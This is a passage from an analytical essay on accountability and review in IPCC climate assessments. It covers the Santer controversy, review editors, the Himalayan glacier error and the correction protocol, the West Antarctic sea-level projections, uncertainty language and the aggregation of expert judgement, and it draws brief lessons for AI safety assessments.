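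The Coalition's account of the meeting supports Santer in one respect. The Coalition concedes that Houghton announced, at the end of the last session, that the lead authors would bring the chapters into line with the summary. But it says he did so after midnight, when most delegates had left and the rest were hurrying to get out before the building closed at one o'clock. The announcement gave the lead authors a kind of permission, but few governments had a real chance to object.

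It also attributes the changes to bringing the chapter into line with its summary, whereas Santer's letter attributes them to answering comments. In July Fred Singer, another critic, reasonably asked in the Journal whether the summary should not follow the science, rather than the other way round. Both texts may have changed in response to the same discussion, but nobody outside could tell which deletions answered reviewers, which matched the summary and which only tidied the chapter. Edwards and Schneider report that the Concluding Summary was removed because no other chapter had one, which is a weak reason for cutting a section that readers would have turned to first.

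The current procedures settle the matter largely in Houghton's favour. After governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may make minor editorial corrections and any changes needed for consistency with the summary. They must give the governments a written list of the consistency changes. Under this rule, Santer probably could not have removed a section to make the format uniform, or kept answering late comments. But the governments in Rome would have had a list of what he had changed, so it would have been hard to call the revision secret.

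### Whether anyone reviewed the chapter properly

Seitz's more serious charge was that the authors had corrupted peer review itself. Edwards and Schneider answer that chapter 8 received far more scrutiny than any journal article. In July 1995 Santer presented the chapter's evidence to about 70 climate scientists at a meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, in a session that lasted hours. Perhaps a quarter of them knew the technical details in depth, but Schneider thought the rest could still recognise slipshod work. The authors changed some of the wording as a result of the session. Hundreds more scientists reviewed the two drafts that followed.

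In Madrid several governments objected to the chapter, and Kenya's only delegate proposed dropping it from the report. The chairman asked the objectors to meet with the authors in a drafting group and agree on new language. The Kenyan delegate, a trained scientist but not a leading climate researcher, was somewhat hostile at first and spent several hours asking Schneider about the models, the data and the statistical tests. When the plenary resumed, the Saudi delegation, which had sent nobody to the drafting group, objected again. The Kenyan delegate then said that he now considered the chapter well written.

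The story shows how someone can have good reason to rely on experts. The Kenyan could not have redone the analysis, but he could question the authors and see how they responded. Schneider tells the story from memory, and he was pleased with the outcome.

However, nobody reviewed the chapter again after Santer's final revision, although a second reader would have needed only an afternoon to compare the two versions. Edwards and Schneider acknowledge the lack of review and compare the revision to an author correcting the proofs of an article, which editors do not send back to referees. The comparison fits a clearer sentence or a new reference better than it fits the removal of a concluding section from a report that governments were about to use in negotiations.

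### Why the critics named Santer

Seitz admitted that he did not know who had made the changes, and he had not phoned Santer or anyone else at the IPCC to ask. He called Santer "the report's lead author", although Santer led only one of its 11 chapters, and concluded that Santer "must presumably take the major responsibility".

It was nevertheless easy to understand why Santer was the target. The rules made lead authors responsible for their chapters, and his name came first on this one. In defending his independence, Bolin and his colleagues wrote that the revision had been under Santer's "full scientific control", which also confirmed that the decisions had been his. Santer took full responsibility for every change.

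The Wall Street Journal then made him look more isolated than he was. It printed his letter without the names of the 40 other signatories, who included the chapter's three other lead authors. It also cut more than half of the letter from the IPCC's leaders, including the explanation of how the review worked. Readers would have seen little sign that other people had asked for the changes and authorised them.

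Santer held all three duties of accountability at once. He had been able to alter the text, he could explain the changes because he had made them, and he bore the consequences. These were severe for a man whom Edwards and Schneider describe as quiet and private. He gave dozens of interviews and spent most of the summer answering the charges instead of doing research. By September he and a colleague were able to joke about it, writing in *Our Critics Provide Valuable Publicity* (Santer and Wigley, 1996) that the accusations had caused many more people to read the report.

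Santer's experience supports the worry that researchers would avoid contentious sections of an AI assessment if it named the section writers. But hiding the names would have left Bolin to answer for edits he had not made, and he would still have had to ask Santer about them. Santer had no record of which comment had led to which change, and no one outside the author team had watched him make the changes.

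### What review editors can and cannot do

In 1999 the IPCC revised its procedures and added review editors to act as outside witnesses. Leclerc, in *Procedures*, treats this as typical of how the organisation responds to criticism. The scientists who ran it would have preferred to argue about the evidence, but found they could not protect the IPCC's credibility without more formal rules.

Review editors help choose the expert reviewers. They advise the lead authors on contentious questions, attend the meetings where the authors discuss the comments, and see that the chapter reflects genuine controversies. If important scientific differences remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex to the report describes them. They also give the governments a written account of the review. Nobody may serve as a review editor for material they have written or reviewed.

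Review editors have no power over the wording. A review editor may tell the lead authors that they have dismissed a good objection, but the authors may reconsider it and still reject it. Responsibility for the final text "remains with the Lead Authors", in the IPCC's words. This seems right, since an outsider with a veto could force a change on authors who would then have to defend it. Review editors still have some leverage through their written account, because few authors would want governments to read that they had ignored their critics.

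The review editors' independence is also limited. The working group's bureau, the small body of elected scientists that runs it, chooses both the review editors and the authors. Normally one of a chapter's review editors sits on the bureau and another is an independent expert. A bureau member who helped pick the lead authors may be reluctant to report that they did a poor job.

A review editor might have helped partly in 1996. The role mainly protects reviewers whose comments the authors might ignore, whereas Seitz accused Santer of changing the text without permission. A review editor could not have told Santer whether he was still allowed to make changes, because the rules did not cover this. But she could have read the late comments with him and suggested that he keep the main caveats from the Concluding Summary. In June she could have written to the Journal that she had seen the comments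 and that the changes addressed them. Seitz might not have believed her, but he would then have had to accuse her as well as Santer.

Separately from creating review editors, the IPCC has, since its 2007 report, published the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses once a report is final. Anyone suspicious of a deletion can now look up who asked for it. This may help a lead author in Santer's position more than a review editor would.

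### Review editors at work

The IPCC's seventh assessment, now under way, still has review editors. Edwards became a lead author in Working Group I for the sixth assessment, some two decades after he first wrote about Santer. He writes that one of his chapter's three review editors was exceptionally diligent and the other two less so.

He does not blame the review editors, who had to follow the review of a highly technical chapter of 100,000 words, with thousands of comments, while doing their ordinary jobs. If a chapter received 5,000 comments, a review editor who spent two minutes on each comment and its reply would need more than four full working weeks. The three working groups received nearly 200,000 comments in total. The outside review of 2010 had already urged the IPCC to make sure that review editors used their authority fully, but that authority is of limited use if they lack the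 time to read the comments.

Before the sixth assessment was final, paid staff in the working group's support unit went back over both rounds of comments and made every chapter team respond to those it had missed. Staff can check that a reply exists, but judging whether it is any good takes a scientist, and review editors seem to have had too little time for that part of their job.

Edwards gives an example of a reply that ought to make a review editor suspicious. Many reviewers of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming were uneasy that it treated a largely untried method of removing carbon dioxide, burning plants for energy and burying the emissions, as viable at large scale. Some lead authors replied that the IPCC must not prescribe policy, which is true but does not answer the objection. Edwards encountered the same reply in his own work and resisted it, though he admits he sometimes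 used it himself. A review editor who only checks that every comment has a reply would accept it, but one who takes seriously the duty to reflect "genuine controversies" would press the authors for a better answer, even though they might not give one.

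## The Himalayan glacier error and the rules for correcting a report

The Asia chapter of the IPCC's 2007 report falsely said that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035, even though all 12 expert comments on that section had received replies. The error stayed in print for almost three years. The embarrassment led to an outside review of the IPCC and a written procedure for correcting its reports. Neither AI assessment seems to have such a procedure.

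### What the paragraph got wrong

The paragraph is in the volume by Working Group II, which covers the impacts of climate change. According to its first sentence, Himalayan glaciers are receding faster than any others, and if warming continues at the current rate, the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner is very high". The next sentence predicts that "its total area" will fall from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by then.

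A glacier specialist would have objected to almost all of this, as Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) did in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a letter to the journal Science. The Himalayan glaciers cover about 33,000 square kilometres, so the area supposedly left in 2035 is three times what exists now. Their rate of retreat is not exceptional. To vanish by 2035, they would have had to lose ice 25 times faster after 1999 than from 1960 to 1999.

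Readers could have caught other mistakes without knowing anything about glaciers. Banerjee and Collins (2010), two graduate students at Yale, point out in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035* that glaciers cannot disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The table meant to show that Himalayan glaciers are receding faster than any others lists only Himalayan glaciers. It also gives the Pindari glacier's retreat as 135.2 metres a year, because somebody divided 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121. The correct figure is about 23 metres a year.

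### Where the date came from

The chapter cites a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had not been peer-reviewed. WWF took the date from a 1999 article in the magazine New Scientist. The article relied on Syed Iqbal Hasnain, an Indian glaciologist who had led a working group on Himalayan glaciers. But the working group's study was unpublished and, according to Cogley and colleagues, gives no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035?* reported that Hasnain denies having proposed one. Hardwig argued that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence, which this chain apparently did not.

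The IPCC report probably cited the wrong source as well. Banerjee and Collins found almost the same two sentences in an April 1999 article in Down to Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. The magazine's table lists the same glaciers in the same order as the IPCC's and contains the same division mistake, whereas WWF's table has the correct rate for Pindari. The figure of 500,000 square kilometres is not in the WWF report.

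Banerjee and Collins suggest that one author pasted the magazine's text into a draft, perhaps as working notes, and that another later added the WWF report because it seemed to cover the same subject. They call this speculation, but it fits the timing, since the WWF reference first appeared in the final draft, after a reviewer had complained about missing references. If they are right, anyone checking the paragraph's source would have opened the wrong document.

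The second sentence goes back to a 1996 paper by the glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov. He expected the total area of the world's glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. Down to Earth attributed the forecast to him but gave the year as 2035, so somebody had rearranged the digits. The IPCC report then applied the worldwide figure to the Himalayas.

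It is less certain that this slip also explains the first sentence. According to The Hindu, the New Scientist article quoted Hasnain as saying the glaciers would vanish within 40 years. If the quotation is accurate, it gives a date of about 2039 without relying on Kotlyakov.

### How it passed the review

The published chapter, *Asia* (Cruz, Harasawa and colleagues, 2007), lists four coordinating lead authors and six lead authors but does not identify who drafted the glacier section. The IPCC's practice of naming authors therefore narrows the search only to those ten people.

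Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised the 2035 claim. One asked the authors to remove the table but gave no reason, and the authors dismissed the request as an "irrelevant editorial comment".

The reviewers of the second draft did much better. The replies below come from the IPCC's *Government and Expert Review of Second Order Draft* (2006), except the reply to Japan, which comes from Banerjee and Collins, who also compared the replies with the final text.

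| Reviewer | Comment | Authors' reply | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | "100,000? You just said it will disappear." | "Missed to clarify this one" | Contradiction remains |
| David Saltz | What does "its" refer to? | "Glaciers" | Still "its" |
| Poh Poh Wong, National University of Singapore | Add glaciers outside Asia, to show that the Himalayan ones recede faster | "Revised the section" | No such glaciers added |
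| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some very large glaciers in the western Himalaya may be growing | Could not get the papers she suggested; would consider them for the final version | Papers not added |
| Clair Hanson, IPCC support staff | Only one reference in the whole section | "More references added" | Two added, one of them the WWF report |
| Government of Japan | Questioned the probabilities | Appropriate revisions made | "Likely" added to the second sentence only |

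Saltz had found the contradiction, and the authors admitted in writing that they had not dealt with it. Their workload helps explain why. The chapter received 526 numbered expert comments on the second draft, many of them about commas. Saltz's question about the 100,000 came between his query about "its" and a request to delete the word "the". The authors were also under pressure to shorten the chapter, which was about a quarter too long.

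In August 2006 the leaders of Working Group II and their support staff wrote that the chapter's authors "haven't properly paid attention to the review comments". The reply was "Hopefully addressed this time", and nobody seems to have checked whether the comments had been addressed.

The chapter's two review editors, Daniel Murdiyarso and Shuzo Nishioka, would have been well placed to make that check, since the authors had to complete the record of replies to the editors' satisfaction. Review editors then signed a form. The IPCC's *Statement by Review Editor* (2008) shows the one Murdiyarso completed for another part of the volume, the Technical Summary. He answered yes to three questions: whether the authors followed the review process, whether the final draft confirms this, and whether the text reflects scientific controversies. If the form for the Asia chapter was the same, each editor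 could approve the handling of 526 comments by answering yes three times.

Government review did not keep the paragraph out either. The volume drew over 40,000 comments from 1,181 experts and 41 governments, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report (AR4)*. But The Hindu reported that neither the Indian government nor any Indian expert questioned the claim about 2035.

The glaciologists of Working Group I were best able to judge the paragraph, having written a detailed and accurate account of the world's glaciers for their own volume. The review comments on the glacier section give no sign that any of them saw it. One of them, Georg Kaser, says he noticed the date a few months before publication and wrote to Murari Lal, a coordinating lead author, urging him to withdraw it. Lal says he received no letter. *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical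 of the IPCC, repeats both statements from a newspaper, and they are not enough to establish what happened. A private letter was a poor way to stop an error, because nobody else would know if the recipient missed it. The IPCC's current procedures call for authors from different working groups to cross-check overlapping material.

### How the error came out

On 13 November 2009, Science reported on an Indian government paper that found no sign of a Himalayan meltdown. Cogley and his colleagues responded in a letter published online on 20 January 2010. By then the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, had repeated the false claim, in good faith according to the letter.

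That same week, the IPCC admitted that the claim was largely unsubstantiated (MIT Technology Review, *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake*, 2010). This was about ten weeks after the article in Science, which is fairly quick for an organisation with no procedure for handling errors. But on 4 February, Banerjee and Collins could still download the section without any warning that it contained a mistake.

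Pachauri answered for the error at a press conference in New Delhi, where he said that people had not followed the established procedures diligently and that he would not resign. He was right about the procedures, but he did not explain who had written the paragraph or why the authors had left Saltz's contradiction in place. Outsiders had to work out most of the story from the drafts and comments, which they could do only because the IPCC had published them.

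### The InterAcademy Council's review

In March 2010 Pachauri and Ban Ki-moon, the UN Secretary-General, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked. They did not ask it to reassess the climate science. A committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro studied the IPCC's procedures, interviewed people who had worked on assessments, and invited comments through a questionnaire. It also read the drafts of the glacier section and the reviewers' comments on them. In August it reported that the assessment process had worked well overall, but that authors short of time did not always consider reviewers' comments carefully.

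The committee's most useful proposal was for review editors to summarise the most significant issues soon after the comments arrive. The authors would answer those issues in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and ignore editorial ones. IPCC (2011), which records the decisions governments took in Kampala, Uganda, sets out the proposal. Under this system, Saltz's contradiction would probably have been on a list of perhaps 20 problems instead of in a spreadsheet with 500 others.

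Governments only partly adopted the proposal. They approved a guidance note that they thought took adequate account of it and "encouraged" the working groups to follow the note. They also raised the maximum number of review editors per chapter to four. But they did not add the summary to the duties in the binding procedures, so a review editor could skip it without breaking a rule.

The committee also wanted clearer guidance on unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources, and labels in the report to identify them. The rules that the IPCC adopted do not require the labels, but they do require authors to give priority to peer-reviewed work and check the quality of every source before using it. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and blogs, broadcasts and personal communications are never acceptable. If a source is not publicly available, the authors must send a copy to the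 support staff, and the secretariat stores it in case someone later alleges an error.

These rules would exclude Down to Earth and New Scientist. They would still allow a report by a campaign group like WWF if the authors checked it. An author who opened the WWF report would have seen that the date came from a magazine, but an author in a hurry could cite it as easily today as in 2006. The AI assessments also rely on work that no journal has reviewed, so the duty to open and judge each source matters at least as much for them.

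The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy until May 2011, when governments adopted one at the committee's request. It covers the IPCC's leaders, authors, review editors and professional support staff, who must disclose interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. Holding a strong scientific opinion does not count as a conflict. Conflicts of interest had come up during the glacier affair because Hasnain was by then working at an institute that Pachauri headed, as Open's *The Melting Truth about Climate Change* reported. There is no sign that this influenced the chapter.

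The IPCC only partly adopted the committee's recommendations on leadership. The committee had proposed an executive director, an executive committee that included outsiders, and a limit of one assessment for the chairman and the heads of the working groups. The IPCC did not appoint an executive director, and it created the executive committee but filled it with its own office-holders. It limited terms of office, with exceptions, but Pachauri stayed on for the next assessment.

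### The procedure for correcting an error

Governments adopted an error protocol in May 2011, 16 months after the IPCC's admission, and amended it in 2013. It covers only errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. Nobody can use it to add newer research or reopen a difference of opinion. For an error in a chapter, it works as follows:

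1. Anybody may report an error to the secretariat, which logs it, acknowledges it and forwards it to the current heads (co-chairs) of the working group.
2. The co-chairs and their bureau decide whether to act. They can close the case only if they all agree that no action is needed.
3. If the case goes ahead, the co-chairs consult the chapter's coordinating lead authors. If those authors are no longer available, the co-chairs choose the best-qualified substitutes.
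4. If the authors agree that there is an error, they draft a correction for the bureau's approval. If they lack the expertise, a team with at least two outside experts and one of the chapter's authors has two months to propose one. Support staff correct simple typing errors.
5. If the authors disagree, they must explain why in writing. Two bureau members and at least one other person then review the case. If they side against the authors and the two sides cannot settle the matter, the IPCC's chairman appoints at least three independent experts.
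6. If there is still no agreement, the chairman signs a "Contested Erratum", a public statement that describes the alleged error and leaves it for a later assessment to resolve.
7. The IPCC posts the correction on its website and the working group's, and the secretariat informs the person who reported the error.

If the mistake also affects the Summary for Policymakers, governments must approve the correction there, though they may delegate this to the executive committee.

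The protocol sensibly divides responsibility between the authors, who have to explain disputed text even years later, and the people currently in office, who have to see that somebody corrects it. The duty to correct therefore remains when a chair leaves, whereas for the International AI Safety Report it might lapse if Bengio left. Authors also cannot suppress a complaint indefinitely, because the critic will at least get a public statement that the dispute exists.

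The procedure can be slow. If the authors resist, the deadlines for appointing and hearing from the two review groups add up to eight months, and the first decision on whether to act has no deadline. The protocol also doesn't require anyone to mark the faulty page in the report, so a reader who downloads a chapter without looking for corrections may miss them.

The correction rules would have let Cogley send his complaint to one address and expect a reply. They would not have helped Kaser, because he gave his warning after the review but before there was a published report to correct.

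If the International AI Safety Report had the same rule, METR's January 2026 revision would probably not count as an error, because it came out when the text was presumably final. A complaint about calling an 80% success rate "reliable" might be rejected as a difference of opinion. A wrong count of safety frameworks would clearly count as an error.

### How much one bad paragraph matters

Many climate scientists thought the critics were exaggerating the importance of the mistake. Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, described it as one error in one paragraph of a 3,000-page report. Jeffrey Kargel, who helped write the correction in Science, told colleagues in *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly* (2010) that it was a "comedy of errors" in an otherwise very accurate document. He was right that the paragraph did not undermine the rest of the science. Glaciers were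 shrinking in most of the world, and Working Group I had described this correctly.

Counting pages is a poor defence of the review process, though. Anyone might miss a single wrong digit, but this paragraph had several independent faults, and two reviewers had asked questions that should have exposed some of them. RealClimate's *The IPCC is not infallible (shock!)* (2010), a post by climate scientists, proposes a better test, which is how an organisation deals with its errors. The IPCC did only moderately well by that test in January 2010. It admitted the mistake promptly once the story was in the news, but outsiders had found it, and readers could still download the uncorrected text.

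Cogley and his colleagues blamed a failure to respect the norms of scientific publication, and Pachauri blamed carelessness about procedures. Both accounts suggest that the existing rules would have been enough if people had followed them. Other chapters described glaciers correctly under the same rules, which supports this view. But it was predictable that some authors with hundreds of comments and a deadline would write "revised" without revising, and under the rules nobody had the job of comparing the replies with the final text.

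The error's consequences are harder to measure. Kargel, Cogley and colleagues wrote in *Himalayan Glaciers* (2011) that it helped trigger a political retreat from climate negotiations and might prove one of the more consequential scientific missteps in history. This seems exaggerated, since the Copenhagen summit had already disappointed its supporters in December 2009, before most people had heard of the error.

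The next assessment gave more cautious figures. Himalayan glaciers would shrink by 45% by 2100 if the Earth warmed by 1.8°C, and by 68% if it warmed by 3.7°C, according to Scientific American's *IPCC Finally Acknowledges Its "Himalayan Blunder"*. Chris Field, one of the assessment's lead authors, called the earlier error "really serious" and said his team had tried to "quadruple check everything". Comparing the replies with the final text would have taken little work for a section as short as the one on glaciers. Banerjee and Collins did it as students, using documents from the IPCC's website.

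## How authors relied on one another over the West Antarctic ice sheet

The Himalayan date was false, so the IPCC could correct it once somebody complained. The same 2007 assessment also misled readers about sea-level rise, though it stated nothing false. Its projected range left out the possibility that the West Antarctic ice sheet would start losing ice much faster, and many readers concluded that the danger had shrunk. Several teams of authors had each handled part of the question, and it is hard to say which team should have answered for the result.

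For *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed scientists and analysed IPCC documents to learn why the IPCC projected the ice sheet's future in 2001 but declined to in 2007. The 2007 assessment cites Oppenheimer's papers on ice sheets, so he was not a detached observer. His co-authors are an anthropologist and a historian of science. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, Curry (2012) reprints long passages from the study and adds her own view as a climate scientist.

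### What the sea-level range left out

In 2001 the IPCC's authors expected the ice sheet to stay stable until 2100. They also estimated the fastest loss they thought possible in the longer term, and warned that this estimate was highly uncertain. While their successors were writing the 2007 report, new observations showed that parts of the ice sheet were already losing ice fairly quickly. Elsewhere in Antarctica, glaciers had sped up after the floating ice shelves in front of them broke apart, and according to *Antarctica and the IPCC*, no existing model could simulate this.

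The 2007 summary projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, depending mainly on emissions. A note in the table described the range as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The authors had assumed that ice from Greenland and Antarctica would keep flowing into the sea at the rate of recent years. Elsewhere in the summary, they warned that the flow could speed up and that there was "no consensus" on how much this would add.

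The 2001 report had given an upper limit of 88 centimetres for sea level rise. Some journalists announced that the IPCC had cut it to 59, and Stefan (2007), in *The IPCC sea level numbers*, complained that many articles and blogs were presenting this as good news. But RealClimate (2007) pointed out that the older figure had included some allowance for uncertainty about ice flow. The new figure left this out because scientists now considered ice flow more uncertain and possibly a more serious problem, which partly explains why the limit fell by a third.

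In *Assessing Assessments*, O'Reilly (2009) reported that many people involved thought the authors brave to leave the ice sheets out, while others thought it a serious error. The authors had no number they could defend, and inventing one would have been worse than leaving the ice sheets out. But instead of a firm upper limit, they could have printed "18 to 59 centimetres, or more if the ice speeds up" in the same table.

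Later research partly supports their reluctance. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* compares estimates of how much Antarctica will add to sea level by 2100. Among those published from 2013 to 2016, the central figures range from 2.4 to 105 centimetres. Scientists are more confident about the distant future. In the simulations described in *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties*, very high emissions always cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to collapse, perhaps as early as 2300.

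### How the IPCC split the question

The 2001 report had a chapter on sea level. In 2007, Working Group I described changes in the ice in chapter 4, changes in sea level in chapter 5 and projections in chapter 10. Working Group II covered the consequences in a separate volume.

Chapter 10 of IPCC (2007) reports that, in climate models, warming brings more snow to Antarctica, which by itself would lower sea level by 0.4 to 2 millimetres a year. It adds that ice loss could outweigh the snow if the ice shelves that hold back the glaciers weakened, and refers the reader to chapter 4 for details. The modellers relied on the observers for signs that the ice was speeding up, and the observers relied on the modellers to work out what would follow. Each group could do its own part properly, but the models could not reproduce what the observers had seen, and apparently no chapter was responsible for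 estimating future changes another way.

Working Group II was bolder, expressing "medium confidence" in its volume (IPCC, 2007) that a warming of 1 to 4°C would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia. This would raise sea level by 4 to 6 metres or more. The group cited the same passage in chapter 10, along with papers by Oppenheimer and others.

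Working Group I could have given a wide range too, as O'Reilly and colleagues note it did for climate sensitivity (how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles). They conclude that the new observations were the main reason for the missing projection, but that new writing teams and reorganised chapters made the uncertainty seem greater.

Curry singles out Jonathan Gregory, a lead author who specialised in sea-level projections, for trying to keep the information consistent across chapters. The IPCC was lucky to have him, because its coordinating lead authors answer for their own chapters and nobody is responsible by default for a question that spans three of them. The International AI Safety Report has the same weakness on a smaller scale, as its two different figures for METR's 80% time horizon show. A named person responsible for each such question would have noticed both problems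 and been the obvious one to ask about them.

### Pressure to agree

For *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues studied the West Antarctic case alongside American assessments of acid rain and international assessments of the ozone layer, and interviewed 42 scientists. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, in Scientific American, summarises their argument that assessments are generally sound and free of deception, but that assessment authors tend to underestimate threats.

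One reason is what the book calls "univocality", the need scientists feel to speak with a single voice. They worry that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. If most experts think a quantity lies between 1 and 10 but a few think it could reach 100, the team reports 1 to 10, because that is the range everyone accepts as possible. The range of 18 to 59 centimetres came about in a similar way, since it covered the part of the rise the authors could agree on.

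Another reason is that scientists expect to lose credibility if they exaggerate a danger, but to lose little if they understate it. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) had already complained of this. He recalls being challenged to name one scientist who shared his fears about sea level. He could not do so on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern among his colleagues in conversations and emails. If he was right about them, an assessment based only on what they were willing to publish would have missed much of what they believed.

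The evidence for a general tendency to underestimate is fairly thin. In *Discerning Experts. The Practices of Scientific Assessment for Environmental Policy*, a review of the book, Stewart (2021) objects that it makes sweeping generalisations from three cases. When a newspaper column later claimed that climate scientists had badly underestimated the pace of change, one scientist replied in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* that polar ice was melting faster than expected, but that many other changes were going essentially as predicted. The Himalayan date was a wild exaggeration, though it came from carelessness and not from a debate among experts.

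The two accounts of the West Antarctic case also differ on whether there was pressure to reach a consensus. None of the people interviewed for the 2012 study mentioned any, but the later summary for Scientific American says the impulse to speak with one voice "arose strongly" in the same debate. Both could be true if the authors put the pressure on themselves without noticing, but then interviews are a weak way to detect it.

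### Whose judgement the text reflects

Even when a chapter team agrees, a few of its members may have done most of the judging. O'Reilly later led a team that observed the IPCC's sixth assessment, attending 12 meetings of its authors and conducting more than 200 interviews. *Inside the IPCC*, by O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, describes chapters with 10 to 15 authors, some of whom hardly took part. One coordinating lead author complained of people who "did zero work", while contributing authors, who rank lower, did more than some lead authors.

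Some authors wanted to take part but found it difficult. Discussions were in English, and less fluent speakers were at a disadvantage when the talk moved fast. Some questions were settled at night in the hotel bar, without parents who were with their children or colleagues from poorer countries who had gone back to cheaper hotels. The researchers found that the final text often over-represented the views of established white men from Europe and America, partly because other authors gave up arguing.

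*The Order of Scientific Assessment* reports that IPCC insiders say only half of an author team contributes meaningfully, but treats this as a common misperception that overlooks how unequal the authors' resources are. Even so, a list of 12 names may not show that three people settled a sentence, and a reader who wrote to one of the other nine about it would get an honest but unhelpful answer.

### What "likely" and "medium confidence" mean

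The IPCC tries to make its authors' judgements comparable by giving them standard terms. In its procedures, it asks them to use "calibrated uncertainty language", based mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature (IPCC, 2012).

Authors use two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, on five levels from very low to very high. Authors assign high confidence when the evidence is plentiful and consistent and experts agree on it, and low confidence when the evidence is a few conflicting studies. They use likelihood when they can put a number on the chance that something has happened or will happen.

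| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors who write "likely" therefore put the chance at two in three or better, a range that includes "very likely". On this scale, the 80% success rate for which Bengio's team used the word "reliably" would be only "likely".

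Authors choose a term by discussion. They first judge the evidence and the agreement, then settle on a level of confidence, and add a likelihood if the evidence supports one. The IPCC's 2010 guidance note warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. It sensibly suggests, but does not require, that each author write down a private judgement before the discussion starts.

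Authors have not always used the terms consistently. In the 2007 report, Working Group I mostly used likelihood and Working Group II mostly used confidence. At that time "medium confidence" meant about a five in ten chance of being right, and this applied to the sentence about 4 to 6 metres. Since 2010 the confidence terms have had no numerical values. The InterAcademy Council found that Working Group II had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to test. Readers also do not always interpret the terms as defined. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues, people tended to take "very likely" to mean a chance well below 90%.

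Standard terms still make it easier to hold authors to account. If a chapter team writes "very likely", a critic can ask why it didn't write "likely", and somebody on the team ought to have an answer. A critic can't ask the same about "could plausibly", because it isn't on a standard scale with a stronger or weaker term to compare it to.

### Why many authors are not many checks

Gregory writes in *Climate change 2007* that Working Group I's report had 152 lead authors and more than 600 expert reviewers, and that officials from 113 governments approved its summary. Most of these people never looked at any given finding, and those who did had often read the same papers, used the same models and talked to one another. The totals therefore don't show how many people independently checked each finding.

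Some simple mathematics shows how much this matters. Suppose that n judges each estimate a quantity and somebody takes the average. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the variance of the average (its typical squared error) is 1/n of a single judge's. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The average is then only as good as one from a smaller number of independent judges:

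effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 experts, this gives an effective number of about nine if r is 0.1 and about three if r is 0.3. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. With r at 0.1, going from 100 experts to 1,000 raises it only from 9.2 to 9.9. Five experts with a correlation of 0.1 have a slightly higher effective number than 100 with a correlation of 0.3.

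The formula assumes that all the judges are equally accurate, that every pair has the same correlation, that the average is unweighted, and that the judges have no shared bias. The last assumption is the most generous. If all the judges rely on a model that cannot simulate glaciers speeding up, their estimates will all be too low, and adding more judges will not correct the error. The values 0.1 and 0.3 are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the correlation among an assessment's authors.

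The judges must also have judged the matter for themselves, so authors who relied on a colleague, as Hardwig allows, do not count towards n. If only three people on a team of 12 assessed the studies, n is three before any correction for correlation. The sensible way to make an assessment more reliable is therefore to have the section read by a few people who disagree with its writer or use different methods.

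### Asking experts separately

In structured expert elicitation, the organisers try to keep the experts' judgements separate by asking each expert the same questions in private. They then combine the answers by a rule they have stated in advance. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* uses an ice-sheet exercise as its example. One question was how much Greenland would add to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. The experts gave separate figures for snow accumulation, meltwater run-off and ice discharge. For each, they gave a middle estimate, a low one with a 5% chance that the true value was lower, and a high one with a 5% chance that it was higher.

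The experts also answered "seed questions", whose answers only the organisers knew. Experts got more weight in the final result if their ranges contained the right answers about as often as they should, without being too wide to be useful.

In 2019 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and his colleagues published the results of such an exercise with 22 experts. The experts' combined middle estimate was that, with 5°C of warming, the ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178. A policymaker could learn from these figures both what the experts expected and how bad they thought the rise might get. The 2007 range gave no idea of how bad it might get.

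*Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* combines expert judgement with data to estimate how much warming would set off fast disintegration in Antarctica. Observations alone give a range of 1.5 to 7.0°C. Adding experts' assessments narrows the range by nearly a third, to 1.8 to 5.6°C. The narrower range is useful if the experts know something that is not in the data, but otherwise it is overconfident.

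Elicitation has other weaknesses. Experts who do well on the seed questions may be no better than the rest at predicting conditions in 2100. The scoring can give a few experts most of the weight. Asking experts in private stops them from copying one another, but they have still read the same journals. A model published in 2016 projected that Antarctica would add far more to sea level than most earlier studies had, and Bamber's experts presumably all knew of it. If they gave it too much credit, all 22 of their estimates share the same error.

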